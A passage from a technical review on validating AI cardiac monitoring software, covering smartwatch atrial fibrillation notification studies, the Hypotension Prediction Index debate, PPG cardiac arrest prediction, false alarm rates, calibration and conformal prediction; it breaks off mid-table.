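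The beat classes depend on the shape of the QRS complex, so a PPG developer can't use them but can still use the rules for episodes and duration. FDA's special controls for PPG rhythm software require clinical testing under the expected conditions of use, proof that the device can detect whether the signal is adequate, and evidence that users understand the result. They set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so the maker has to propose and justify its own minimums.

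### From false windows to one notification

A watch that judges every 30-second window makes 2,880 judgements a day. At a specificity of 99%, a wearer without atrial fibrillation would get about 29 false results daily, so products wait for repeated findings. Apple's 2018 feature attempts a one-minute reading about every four hours, while the wearer is still, and notifies when five of six consecutive readings within 48 hours are irregular. If each reading had an independent 5% chance of being falsely irregular, the chance of at least five in six would be

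6 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95 + 0.05⁶ ≈ 0.0000018

or about one in 560,000. Errors are rarely independent, however. If a wearer's premature beats make 60% of readings irregular, the same formula gives 23%. Repetition removes random errors and leaves the persistent ones, so the specificity of the finished product depends heavily on how many people with premature beats the study enrolled.

The rule also removes short episodes. Five consecutive readings at four-hour intervals span 16 hours, so a single shorter episode could not trigger a notification on its own if the watch kept strictly to that interval. A watch can shorten the wait by taking extra readings after the first irregular one. With readings every 15 minutes from then on, five of them span one hour, but an ordinary reading still has to fall early enough in the episode. For an episode of d hours, between one and five, the chance is

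(d − 1) / 4

A two-hour episode has a 25% chance of triggering a notification even if the software classifies every reading correctly, and a 50-minute episode has no chance. *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches* reports that the Fitbit algorithm monitors more continuously and needs at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm. The algorithm can therefore catch shorter episodes than a watch that samples every few hours.

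Studies of ECG patches often count any atrial fibrillation of 30 seconds or more. A notification feature that alerts only after repeated detections will miss many people who meet that threshold, even if the underlying model is excellent. The maker should therefore state the shortest episode the product is meant to find, and report sensitivity by episode length. Missing short episodes may be acceptable. *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms*, a review by Pantelidis, Vythoulkas-Biotis and colleagues (2026), describes the value of treating atrial fibrillation that causes no symptoms and is found only by long monitoring as still debatable.

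### The large wearable studies

Two very large studies recruited people through an app and notified those with an irregular pulse. The researchers then mailed an ECG patch, which participants wore for about a week.

| | Apple Heart Study | Fitbit Heart Study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 419,297 | 455,699 |
| Received a notification | 0.52% | 1% |
| Received one, aged 65 or over | 3.2% | 3.6% |
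| Had atrial fibrillation on the later patch | 34% of 450 | 32% of 1,057 |
| New notification during patch wear coincided with atrial fibrillation | 84% | 98% |

The Apple results appear in *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, a review, and in *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS collaborative statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021), a statement by heart rhythm societies. Neither the 34% nor the 84% is the positive predictive value of a first notification, which probably lies between them. Atrial fibrillation comes and goes, and the patch arrived by post after the notification, so the 34% leaves out people whose notification was correct but whose rhythm was normal by then. The 84% covers people who had already received one notification and then received another while wearing the patch. Atrial fibrillation was far more common among them than among watch owners in general, which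 raises the positive predictive value. Only 450 of the 2,161 people notified returned a patch with usable data, and they may differ from the rest.

Fitbit's figure of 98.2% comes from 225 people, and Innolitics gives its lower confidence limit as 96.4%. Fitbit's stricter repeat rule probably explains part of its advantage over Apple. Apple's later summary also reports 98.2%, but as the share of 57 notified people who had atrial fibrillation or another clinically relevant arrhythmia. Counting only atrial fibrillation, the share was 78.9%.

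Those 57 people were among the 226 whose data Apple submitted to FDA in 2018. The study mainly tested whether each irregular one-minute reading coincided with atrial fibrillation. It did in 66.6% of cases, and the study missed its preset goal. FDA authorised the feature anyway, citing the result for notifications and the finding that 41.6% of the group had atrial fibrillation at some point during their week wearing the patch.

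Those numbers also give a rough sensitivity of 48%, since about 94 of the 226 people had atrial fibrillation on the patch and 45 received a notification that coincided with it. Many of the others may have had episodes too short to meet the repeat rule.

Neither large study could measure sensitivity across its participants, because people without a notification received no patch. Apple's next version, from 2021, had a study designed to measure it. Innolitics' *IRNF App* describes 573 people, some with diagnosed atrial fibrillation and some with no history of it, who wore the watch and a patch for up to 13 days. Of the 140 people whose patch showed atrial fibrillation, 124 received a matching notification, a sensitivity of 88.6%. Of the 292 whose patch showed none, 290 received no notification, a specificity of 99.3%. The other 141 participants either did not finish or were included only in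 secondary analyses.

The gap between 48% and 88.6% may come partly from the newer algorithm, a convolutional neural network, and partly from differences between the participants. The later study included patients already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, who tend to have longer episodes. The feature is meant for people without a diagnosis.

Of the 126 notifications, 124 were correct, partly because nearly a third of the people analysed had atrial fibrillation. If 1% of wearers had undetected atrial fibrillation and the accuracy stayed the same, 57% of notifications would be correct. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on only two false notifications. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the false notification rate is about 2.5%, and at that rate only about 27% of notifications would be correct. Most participants in the large app-based studies were young. According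 to *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, a 2025 perspective, the Huawei Heart Study enrolled 187,912 people with a mean age of 35, and the sensitivity of smartwatches in different populations is unknown.

In its 2021 study, Apple also ran the old and new algorithms on the same sensor recordings and tested whether the new one was at least nearly as good for each person. It had held back a dataset, which it used once, after locking the model. A maker who wants to replace a simple rhythm algorithm with a foundation model can use both methods on stored raw PPG before asking anyone to wear a patch.

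### How foundation models compare with this evidence

Since 2025, published tests of PPG foundation models for atrial fibrillation have mostly scored short labelled segments, and a model that led on one dataset fell behind logistic regression on another. Segment scores don't directly measure how often a watch would send false notifications. In Kataria and colleagues' benchmark, the best F1 on the Stanford data was 93.9%, with atrial fibrillation in about 31% of segments. If sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 93.9%, the model would flag about 2.7% of the segments without atrial fibrillation. At that rate, a watch that classified 25-second segments all day would falsely flag about 95 of 3,456 segments in a healthy wearer. Requiring repeated flags before a notification could remove most of these errors or very few, depending on whether they come from random noise or from the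 same people's premature beats, and an F1 score doesn't distinguish these cases.

Some foundation models learn features during pre-training that identify the person, and many datasets contain people who are either in atrial fibrillation throughout or never in it. A model could therefore score well on these datasets by recognising older people with stiff arteries. Developers can check for this by testing the model on people recorded both in and out of atrial fibrillation and computing the AUROC within each person. This AUROC will be near 0.5 if the model only recognises patients and well above 0.5 if it detects the rhythm.

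The next step is to freeze the model and its repeat rule, replay weeks of continuous PPG from people wearing a reference patch, and count notifications per person. A foundation model has to beat the algorithms in the Apple and Fitbit studies, which already work with little more than pulse intervals. The most useful gain would be in people with premature beats, or in finding shorter episodes at the same rate of false notifications.

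### Rhythm software cleared in 2026

PulseAI (2026), a Belfast company, announced on 5 November that the FDA had cleared its arrhythmia analysis software for wearables. The software reads ECGs, so it belongs at the confirmation step, after a PPG notification or when a wearer feels symptoms. Love Ballymena's *NI AI firm secures US clearance for technology to improve heart rhythm* (2026) links the announcement to a study of 296 people in which the software cut inconclusive results from Apple Watch ECGs by 92%. The study, *Accounting for inconclusive results and repeated testing*, came out in November 2025 with funding from PulseAI.

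The paper scored the same recordings in three ways. Apple's algorithm had a sensitivity of 96.1% with inconclusive results excluded, 78.1% with them counted as wrong, and 92.2% with up to three attempts allowed. PulseAI's network reached 98.4% under both of the last two methods, with specificities of 96.1% and 96.6%, respectively. Allowing three attempts comes closest to how people use a watch, since most will try again after an inconclusive result. The study took place at one teaching hospital in Ireland, so accuracy on recordings made at home still needs testing. The clearance also provides no evidence for a PPG foundation model.

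Another 2026 clearance does concern PPG. EconoTimes' *Masimo Says FDA Cleared AFib Detection for Radius VSM Monitor* (2026) reports that Masimo added atrial fibrillation detection to a wearable monitor, as a prompt for an ECG. Three clinicians read the reference ECG strips, and Masimo reported a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 100%, without giving the study size. A specificity of 100% in 30 people without atrial fibrillation is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as about 10%, and in 300 such people with a rate as high as about 1%. If 10% of patients have atrial fibrillation, a 10% false alarm rate would make about half the alerts wrong. A hospital should ask how many people were studied and how many of them had other irregular rhythms.

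Some manufacturers will license a rhythm algorithm. In October 2026, FDA cleared an ECG analysis library from Monebo Technologies that other companies build into their devices (*FDA Clears ECG Arrhythmia Analysis Library*, Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, 2026). A cleared library saves work, but the manufacturer still has to test it with its own electrodes and filters.

### Predicting atrial fibrillation from a normal ECG

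Some ECG models estimate whether a person has had atrial fibrillation, or will have it, from a recording in normal rhythm. Pantelidis and colleagues distinguish this from detecting an arrhythmia while it is happening, as watches do. The reference for detection is an ECG from the same moment, whereas prediction needs months or years of follow-up, and a person counts as negative only if the follow-up was thorough enough to find atrial fibrillation.

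The best-known model, from the Mayo Clinic, was trained on 649,931 normal-rhythm ECGs and had an AUROC of 0.87. Patients counted as positive if they had atrial fibrillation recorded before the ECG or within 31 days after it, so the AUROC reflects both detection of hidden disease and prediction of future disease. Among people in the community without known atrial fibrillation, the model's output predicted new cases with a C-statistic of about 0.69, similar to that of CHARGE-AF, a risk score based on factors such as age, blood pressure and medical history.

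Age probably explains much of the performance of such models. Pantelidis and colleagues describe a single-lead model whose AUROC was 0.88 in an unmatched group and 0.76 when patients with and without atrial fibrillation were matched for age and sex. Another model, for handheld ECGs, had an AUROC of about 0.80 in a group of mixed ages and 0.62 in a group of older patients of similar age. Developers should report the matched result, because a doctor already knows the patient's age.

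*Artificial intelligence–enabled sinus electrocardiograms for the detection of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation* (Tarabanis, Koesmahargyo et al., 2025) describes a model that combines the ECG with the variables in the CHARGE-AF risk score. The model had an AUROC of 0.89 in New York and 0.90 in nearby suburban practices. On 306 patients in Greece it reached 0.85, about the same as a network using the CHARGE-AF variables alone. The positive examples were normal-rhythm ECGs taken up to 90 days before or after one that showed atrial fibrillation. ECGs taken afterwards may show the effects of treatment, such as a drug that slows the heart, so the model may partly be detecting patients who have already been diagnosed. Scoring only the ECGs taken before the first episode would test this.

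In the New York test set, 20% of patients had atrial fibrillation and 54% of the model's positive results were correct. With the same sensitivity of 78% and specificity of 84%, about 9% would be correct in a population where 2% have undetected atrial fibrillation. That may be enough to decide who should wear a patch, but it is far too low to justify starting a blood thinner without an ECG that shows the arrhythmia. *Atrial Fibrillation and Cognitive Decline* describes trials of screening with watches and patches, such as EQUAL and AMALFI, which test what such monitoring finds.

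## Validating alarms and early warnings at the bedside

An alarm for a dangerous fall in blood pressure has to sound sooner than a watch's notification of possible atrial fibrillation, which can wait hours for repeated findings. A nurse has to respond each time the alarm sounds. The software repeats its prediction on the same patient all day, and most patients never have the event, so false alarms can add up. Staff who answer many false alarms come to respond slowly or not at all, a problem known as alarm fatigue. A study that scores each recording once doesn't measure how quickly the alarm sounds, how many false alarms it produces over a day, or how staff respond.

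### Counting alarms per patient-day

Suppose software predicts every five minutes whether a patient is about to deteriorate, and 1% of its predictions in stable patients are false positives. Suppose also that there is one deterioration per 50 patient-days of monitoring, and the software predicts 80% of these events.

False alarms per patient-day: 288 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9

True alarms per patient-day: 0.8 / 50 = 0.016

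Share of alarms that are true: 0.016 / (0.016 + 2.88) ≈ 0.6%

A unit with 20 patients would get about 58 false alarms a day and one true alarm every three days. If staff will accept four false alarms for each true one, the software can raise at most one false alarm per patient every 16 days. That requires a specificity of 99.98% for each prediction.

The result also depends on what counts as one alarm. If false positives come in runs of six and the monitor sounds once per run, false alarms fall to 0.48 per patient-day and the share of alarms that are true rises to about 3%. Silencing the monitor for a period after each alarm has a similar effect, but it won't sound again if the patient gets worse during that period. Testers should therefore evaluate alarms as the product will sound them.

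Validation should also measure warning time, the interval between the alarm and the event. An alarm 20 seconds before a fall in blood pressure counts as a detection but leaves too little time to treat it. The protocol should set the shortest useful warning in advance and count alarms that give less warning as misses.

### How the test windows flatter a model

Developers often choose test recordings by outcome, taking a window from the hour before each event and calm windows from patients who had no event. This leaves out most of a patient's stay, including the moments most likely to cause false alarms, such as a drop in blood pressure that recovers on its own. Developers also choose how many calm windows to include, so the share of alarms that are correct in such a test doesn't predict the share on a ward.

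Treatment can make alarms look better or worse than they are. If a nurse has already started a drug to raise blood pressure, the nurse learns nothing new from an alarm a minute later, and the model may even be detecting the drug's effect. If the nurse prevents the event, a correct alarm is counted as false. Testers should record when staff first acted, credit only alarms before that time, and report results with and without the treated periods.

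A test can also leave out a comparison with the vital sign already on the screen. Current blood pressure is a strong predictor of blood pressure five minutes later, just as the last blood test result beat most models that estimate laboratory values.

### The Hypotension Prediction Index

The Hypotension Prediction Index, developed by Edwards Lifesciences, is a well-studied commercial warning computed from a waveform, though it isn't a foundation model. It analyses the arterial pressure wave from an arterial line or a finger cuff and shows a number from 0 to 100. A higher number means a greater chance that mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average over the heartbeat) will soon drop below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. The alarm sounds at 85 by default.

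The developers of the Hypotension Prediction Index examined 3,022 features of the arterial pressure waveform and more than 2.6 million combinations of them, and kept 23 in a logistic regression. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, found a flaw in how the training and test data were chosen. The positive examples were moments 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode of hypotension, whatever the pressure at the time. The negative examples came from the middle of 30-minute stretches in which mean arterial pressure (MAP) stayed above 75 mmHg, so in these data a MAP below 75 always preceded hypotension.

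A model could therefore reach a specificity of 100% from the current pressure alone. The published test results fit this pattern: specificity was about 100% at a sensitivity above 60%, and the AUROC was 0.95 five minutes ahead. The developers also excluded episodes that clinicians had caused, for instance by clamping a vessel or moving the patient, according to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, a 2022 review.

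The maker's reply, *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (Davies, Sessler and colleagues, 2024), shows the size of the distortion caused by the original selection rule. It reanalysed 2,022 patients; five of the 14 authors worked for Edwards at the time. In patients with an arterial line, only 18% of moments with a MAP of 72 mmHg were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes. The original rule would have kept moments from that 18% and dropped the other 82%.

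For the reanalysis, the researchers took a reading every 20 seconds and checked whether hypotension followed. The index's AUROC at five minutes fell only from 0.957 to 0.923, which Davies and colleagues present as confirmation that the index works. But mean arterial pressure (MAP) alone had an AUROC of 0.932 on the same data.

Defenders of the index offer three arguments against using mean arterial pressure (MAP) instead. At a MAP of 75, the index ranged from 7 to 98, so it does not treat that pressure as certain hypotension. This rebuts the strongest version of the criticism, but a range shows only the extremes. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, a 2025 review, cites a rank correlation of 0.99 between the index and MAP in 100 surgical patients, so the two ranked the measurements in nearly the same order.

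Davies and colleagues point out that the current value of any vital sign predicts its near future. Current heart rate, for example, predicted whether heart rate would be below 50 beats per minute ten minutes later with an AUROC of 0.980. A new alarm therefore has to predict better than the current value alone.

Their third argument is that an alarm at a MAP of 72 would lead to overtreatment, because 82% of such moments did not lead to hypotension. But most of the index's alarms are false too. In a 2024 study of 100 surgical patients by Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, 31.9% of the index's alarms were true, compared with 32.9% for a MAP threshold of 72 mmHg. A threshold of 73 agreed with the index's alarm 97% of the time.

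### What a delay of 40 seconds does

The monitor shows a popup alert when the hypotension prediction index stays at 85 or above for 40 seconds. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared the index with simple mean arterial pressure alarms in 91 patients who had 448 episodes of hypotension during surgery.

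| Alert | Average warning (minutes) | Alerts that were true | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or above for 40 seconds | 2.6 | 56% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or above, immediate | 2.4 | 31% | 1.1% |
| MAP below 70 mmHg, immediate | 1.8 | 32% | 1.4% |
| MAP below 72 mmHg, immediate | 2.2 | 27% | 0.8% |
| MAP below 75 mmHg, immediate | 3.5 | 20% | 3.0% |

If these shares hold across all 448 episodes, the popup raises about one false alert per hour of surgery and the immediate alert nearly three. The popup looks much better than any MAP alarm that doesn't have to persist for 40 seconds. Adding that requirement to the MAP alarm largely removed the differences in warning time, true alerts and missed episodes. The popup's advantage came mainly from the delay, so developers should give the simple baseline the same delay as their model.

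The patients in this study had about 30 episodes per day of monitoring, roughly 1,500 times as many as in the hypothetical example. An alert that is correct half the time during surgery could be wrong nearly every time on a ward where the event is rare.

### The randomised trials

Most trials compared usual care with care guided by the index and a treatment protocol. Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, found less hypotension in the index group among 99 patients, but also more time with high blood pressure, a sign of overtreatment. A trial of 214 patients found no reduction in hypotension. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, the trial's investigators attributed this to anaesthetists not following the alerts, perhaps because the warning was too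 short or the protocol too complex.

*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, with 917 patients at 28 hospitals. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the index group and 7.0% of the usual-care group. The confidence interval for the risk ratio, 0.54 to 1.49, is consistent with a large benefit or a large harm. Complications occurred in 31.9% of the index group and 29.7% of the usual-care group. The investigators recorded neither blood pressure during surgery nor whether staff followed the protocol, so the trial can't show whether the index failed to prevent hypotension or whether preventing it failed to protect the kidneys.

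*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients. Use of the index shortened hypotension by about 20 minutes in the seven smaller trials, which had 617 patients. Kidney injury, complications and deaths did not differ significantly, but those results come mainly from the eighth, larger trial. The reviewers also rated the hypotension results at high risk of bias because staff knew which patients had the index. Edwards funded several of the early trials, according to *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications*, a 2026 review.

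Trials in other kinds of surgery mostly show the same pattern. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial of 150 lung surgery patients in which the index group had less hypotension but no less kidney injury (5 of 75 patients, compared with 3 of 71). The clearest benefit that patients could feel was in *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension*, a trial that analysed 96 women having elective caesarean sections. The index group had less nausea and vomiting as well as less hypotension.

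The strongest evidence for the index comes from a small three-group trial in jaw and face surgery, *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*. Patients treated under a protocol with the index had less hypotension than the control group, while patients treated under a similar protocol without it did not. The alert therefore seems to make the protocol more effective, but the evidence is weak because the trial planned only about 25 patients per group. The design also can't show whether the benefit came from the waveform analysis or would have come from any earlier alarm. A trial could test this by giving the comparison group a MAP alarm at 72 mmHg with a 40-second delay.

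### Predicting cardiac arrest from PPG

In *Continuous Cardiac Arrest Prediction in ICU using PPG Foundation Model*, Kataria, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used the foundation model GPT-PPG to predict a rarer event, cardiac arrest within the next 24 hours, using only the PPG signal from a finger clip. The model turns each 30-second segment into features, and a second network combines an hour of them into one prediction. The Emory group trained and tested it on 200 patients who had an arrest and 1,000 who did not, all from intensive care in San Francisco.

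The best version, which was fine-tuned, had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for the same network with frozen weights, 0.61 for a frequency analysis of the pulse, and 0.55 for measurements of its shape. This is a respectable result for a single sensor, but the test resembles the one that inflated the apparent performance of the hypotension index.

For patients who had an arrest, the data covered the period from 25 hours to one hour before it. For the others, the researchers used the last 24 hours in intensive care. In the group's follow-up, *Wav2Arrest 2.0*, Kataria, Fattahi and colleagues (2025) concede that those last 24 hours may be the recovery phase. A model can then do well by separating patients who are nearly ready to leave from patients who are very ill, but staff need it to identify the few very ill patients who will arrest. The AUROC rose only from 0.79 a day before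 the arrest to 0.82 an hour before, as one would expect if the model mostly recognises severe illness and detects little of the final decline.

The researchers filled gaps in the signal with zeros. If patients near discharge take off the finger clip more often, a model could identify who is recovering from the gaps alone, so a developer should test a model that receives only the pattern of gaps. GPT-PPG was also pre-trained on intensive care data from the same San Francisco hospital, so a reviewer should ask whether that data included the test patients. Pre-training on that hospital's signals also gives GPT-PPG an advantage in the follow-up's comparison, where it scored 0.74, MOMENT 0.66 and PaPaGei 0.57.

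The AUROC gives a rough alarm rate if we assume that scores for hours before an arrest and for all other hours are normally distributed with equal variance. Catching half of the pre-arrest hours would then mean flagging about 13% of the others, or three false alerts per patient-day with hourly predictions. If one arrest occurred per 50 patient-days, about 7% of alerts would come within a day before an arrest. The published area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of alerts that are true across all cut-offs, was 0.34. It would be much lower on a real unit, because 11% of the test predictions came before an arrest and such hours are rarer in practice.

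In the follow-up, the researchers tried to stop the model from memorising patients. They trained another network to recognise 7,068 people from their PPG, then penalised the arrest model for keeping features that revealed identity. The AUROC of a small version rose from 0.74 to 0.80. Training the model to estimate the time until the arrest also helped, mostly 12 to 24 hours ahead, but close to the event its time estimates were worse than random. The test group, 20% of the patients, had only about 40 arrests, so an AUROC of 0.79 is uncertain by about 0.09 either way, and some of the gain may be chance.

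The next test should use another hospital, as Kataria and colleagues also propose. It should run the model through every hour of every stay and compare it with heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen readings from the same patients.

### Silencing false arrhythmia alarms

A model can also reduce alarms by checking those the monitor raises. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles, can be fatal within minutes, but movement can produce a similar-looking ECG and trigger a false alarm. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, call these false alarms a leading contributor to alarm fatigue.

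Their network, which is not a foundation model, also learns during training to produce a plausible arterial pressure wave. It does this through a physical model that treats the arteries as an elastic reservoir draining through a resistance. Movement artifacts on the ECG have no matching pressure wave, so this second task discourages the network from relying on them. The network uses only the ten seconds before the alarm, so it doesn't have to delay a real one. It scored 85.1 on VTaC, a set of annotated alarms, five points above the previous best. *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (Farayola, Michael and colleagues, 2025) also used VTaC.

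That number is a Challenge Score, a measure from a 2015 competition on false alarms:

Score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

Here TP is the number of true alarms that the software lets through, TN the false alarms it silences, FP the false alarms it lets through and FN the true alarms it silences. The weight of 5 penalises silencing a true alarm, but perhaps not enough. If 250 of 1,000 alarms are true, software that silences 600 false alarms and 10 true ones scores 80.8, while software that silences 700 false alarms and 25 true ones scores 84.1. The second program scores higher even though it silences 15 more true alarms.

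A hospital should ask what share of true alarms a model silences, with a confidence interval. PPG foundation models are in principle suited to identifying false alarms, because a finger clip can show a steady pulse while the ECG electrodes are moving, and GPT-PPG's developers have tested it on false arrhythmia alarms. But some patients keep a pulse during ventricular tachycardia, so a pulse alone doesn't justify silencing the alarm.

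### Running the model silently

Before staff see any alerts, the developer can run the locked software on live monitors with its output hidden. This silent mode exposes problems that stored recordings miss, such as late data, disconnected sensors and patients the developers would have filtered out. Rellum and colleagues' study followed this design only in part, because clinicians could not see the index during surgery but the researchers calculated its alerts afterwards.

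Silent testing is slow when events are rare. To estimate a catch rate of 80% to within ten percentage points, a study needs about 60 events. At one event per 50 patient-days, that takes about 3,000 patient-days, or five months on a full 20-bed unit. The false alarm rate becomes clear much sooner, so a developer can stop the test early if the rate exceeds what the staff agreed to accept.

Clinicians who don't know the model's output should decide which events were real and when treatment began. The software should log every alert as it would have sounded, along with the alerts that a simple threshold on the current vital sign would have produced with the same delay. The developer then checks whether an event followed each alert within a useful interval, such as the 3 to 10 minutes that Enevoldsen and Vistisen suggest for low blood pressure, and whether an alert came in that interval before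 each event.

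## Handling noisy, uncertain and generated signals

A silent run on live monitors includes signals that developers usually filter out, such as those from a loose finger clip or a watch worn while walking. For each signal, the software can give a result, abstain (give no result), or repair the signal and then give a result. With any of these options, an ordinary accuracy figure can leave out errors.

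### The order of the checks

A neural network outputs a probability for any input, including pure noise, so its confidence means little until the software has confirmed that the signal is readable and resembles the network's training data.

| Check, in order | What the software measures | What should follow a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signal quality | Visible beats, clipping, movement | A request for a tighter strap or a new recording |
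| Resemblance to the training data | How well the pre-trained network predicts the signal, or how far its features lie from those of training recordings | Review by a person, or an ECG |
| Confidence | The predicted probability, compared with an upper and a lower cut-off | A longer recording, or an ECG |

The software should answer only when a recording passes all three checks. It should log the reason each time it abstains, because a rise in loose straps and a rise in unfamiliar signals need different remedies.

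Quality rules for ECG can be lenient. *BenchECG and xECG* (2025), a benchmark for ECG models, discards recordings with missing values and those that combine high variance with voltages above 15 millivolts, more than ten times the height of a typical QRS complex. PPG quality is harder to judge. *MoWaveQFormer* (2026) shows that walking adds energy between 1 and 2.5 hertz, or 60 to 150 cycles per minute, so a wearer's steps can look like a clean, regular pulse and pass a quality check. The check can also reject an irregular heartbeat because it looks like noise. An accelerometer is a safer basis for rejecting recordings because it detects movement without depending on heart rhythm.

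Generative models have an advantage in checking whether a signal resembles their training data because they assign a likelihood to each signal. Chen and colleagues found on two datasets that GPT-PPG generally performed worse on signals with lower likelihoods. But Davies and colleagues attribute the higher prediction error of their ECG model to the many abnormal rhythms in its data. A low likelihood may therefore reflect an abnormal rhythm, so the software should never report it as a "normal" result.

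### Accuracy and coverage

Coverage is the share of recordings for which the software gives an answer. An accuracy figure reported without coverage can make a worse system look better. In an invented example, a detector receives one recording from each of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are in atrial fibrillation. Its developer then adds a quality filter that rejects 300 recordings as unreadable. It rejects 40% of the recordings with atrial fibrillation and 29% of the others, because irregular pulses resemble noise.

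| | Every recording answered | 300 recordings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings with atrial fibrillation that get an answer | 100 | 60 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 54 |
| Sensitivity among those answered | 80% | 90% |
| People with atrial fibrillation not found | 20 | 46 |
| False alarms | 90 | 32 |

The developer can truthfully report that sensitivity rose from 80% to 90%, although the system now misses more than twice as many people. The figure that matters to a hospital is

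Overall sensitivity = share of true cases answered × sensitivity among those answered = 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%

The filter still has some value because it removes most of the false alarms and reduces the number of people with atrial fibrillation who receive a false "no" from 20 to 6. Another 40 receive no result, which does less harm if the software asks them to try again. If repeat recordings are as accurate as the first ones, about 72% of those 40 would need a readable repeat for the system to find 80 people again, so the developer should measure what share get one.

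Discarding some recordings can raise a model's F1, but does not always do so. In earlier results that Chen and colleagues list for detecting atrial fibrillation in the Stanford data, BayesBeat's F1 rose from 0.671 on all recordings to 0.754 on the 54% that its developers kept. DeepBeat's F1 was 0.652 on all recordings and 0.646 on the 28% kept, so discarding most of the data did not improve it. The largest version of GPT-PPG reached 0.847 on all recordings. Filtering can also change F1 just by changing the share of recordings that show atrial fibrillation, even if the model is no better at classifying any of them.

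### Probability calibration

Abstaining on confidence works only if the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Developers often disturb that match when they fine-tune, because they balance the labels. Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, trained two detectors on 37,102 signals with atrial fibrillation and the same number without. A network trained on equal numbers learns probabilities for a world in which half of all recordings show the condition. In a different population, the correction is

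new odds = old odds × (odds of the condition in the new population / odds in training)

If a model is calibrated on data in which half the recordings show atrial fibrillation, an output of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. In a clinic where 10% of recordings show it, the odds become 4 × (1/9), a probability of 31%. If 1% do, the probability is 4%. This calculation assumes that recordings with atrial fibrillation look the same in the clinic as in the calibration data, and that recordings without it do too. A new sensor or milder disease would change how the recordings look.

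Fine-tuning can also make a network overconfident. Once it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1. A common repair, temperature scaling, raises the odds of each prediction to the power 1/T. Developers choose T using data from people held out from training. With T = 2, an output of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and the ranking of patients stays the same. A single T can't correct a model that is overconfident when people stand but well calibrated when they lie down, and developers must refit T after each round of fine-tuning.

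Recalibration cannot fix a model that ranks patients badly. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-PPG on labels from one hospital's automated alarms and tested it on the Stanford data, where its AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance. When fine-tuned on Stanford data, it reached 0.94.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. The developer takes, say, 1,000 held-out recordings with known labels and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the network gave to its true label. For a 90% guarantee, the cut-off is the 901st smallest score. For a new recording, the software lists every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off. A rhythm detector can output "atrial fibrillation", "no atrial fibrillation", both or neither.

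At least 90% of the sets are guaranteed to contain the true label, for any network, provided that the new recordings come from the same mix of patients and devices as the 1,000. Papers call this share "coverage", but they also use that word for the share of recordings that get a definite answer, so "containment" is a clearer name.

With only two labels, the guarantee is weak. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that a system can reach 90% containment by listing both labels for 90% of patients and only the wrong label for the rest. Every definite answer would then be wrong. Using electrical recordings from the womb, *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reported containment near 90%, but 72.7% of the sets held both outcomes.

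The guarantee also holds only on average across all recordings. If 1% of recordings show atrial fibrillation, software that always lists only "no atrial fibrillation" includes the correct label 99% of the time but misses every case. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in skin images, where the sets contained the correct label too often for common moles and not often enough for melanoma. Setting a separate cut-off for each label fixes this problem but requires enough recordings of the rare condition.

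The guarantee no longer holds in a new population. Mehrtens and colleagues restored it for tissue images from new clinics by resetting the cut-off on 1,000 local images. For seizure detection from brain recordings, Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, improved containment by more than 20 percentage points by personalising the cut-offs. For accurate definite answers, Mehrtens and colleagues instead recommend selective classification, which sets a confidence cut-off so that answers above it reach a stated accuracy with high probability.

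Sološenko and colleagues tested whether a conformal check detects a corrupted PPG. They simulated 260,000 signals of 25 seconds each and added four kinds of artefact lasting 4, 8 or 12 seconds. One detector was a neural network that received the raw signal, and the other received measurements of rhythm irregularity and a signal quality index. Neither was a foundation model. The table shows the effect of a sensor shifting on the skin for 12 seconds, with the guarantee set at 90%.

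| | Raw-signal network | Rhythm measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, clean signal | 92% | 94% |
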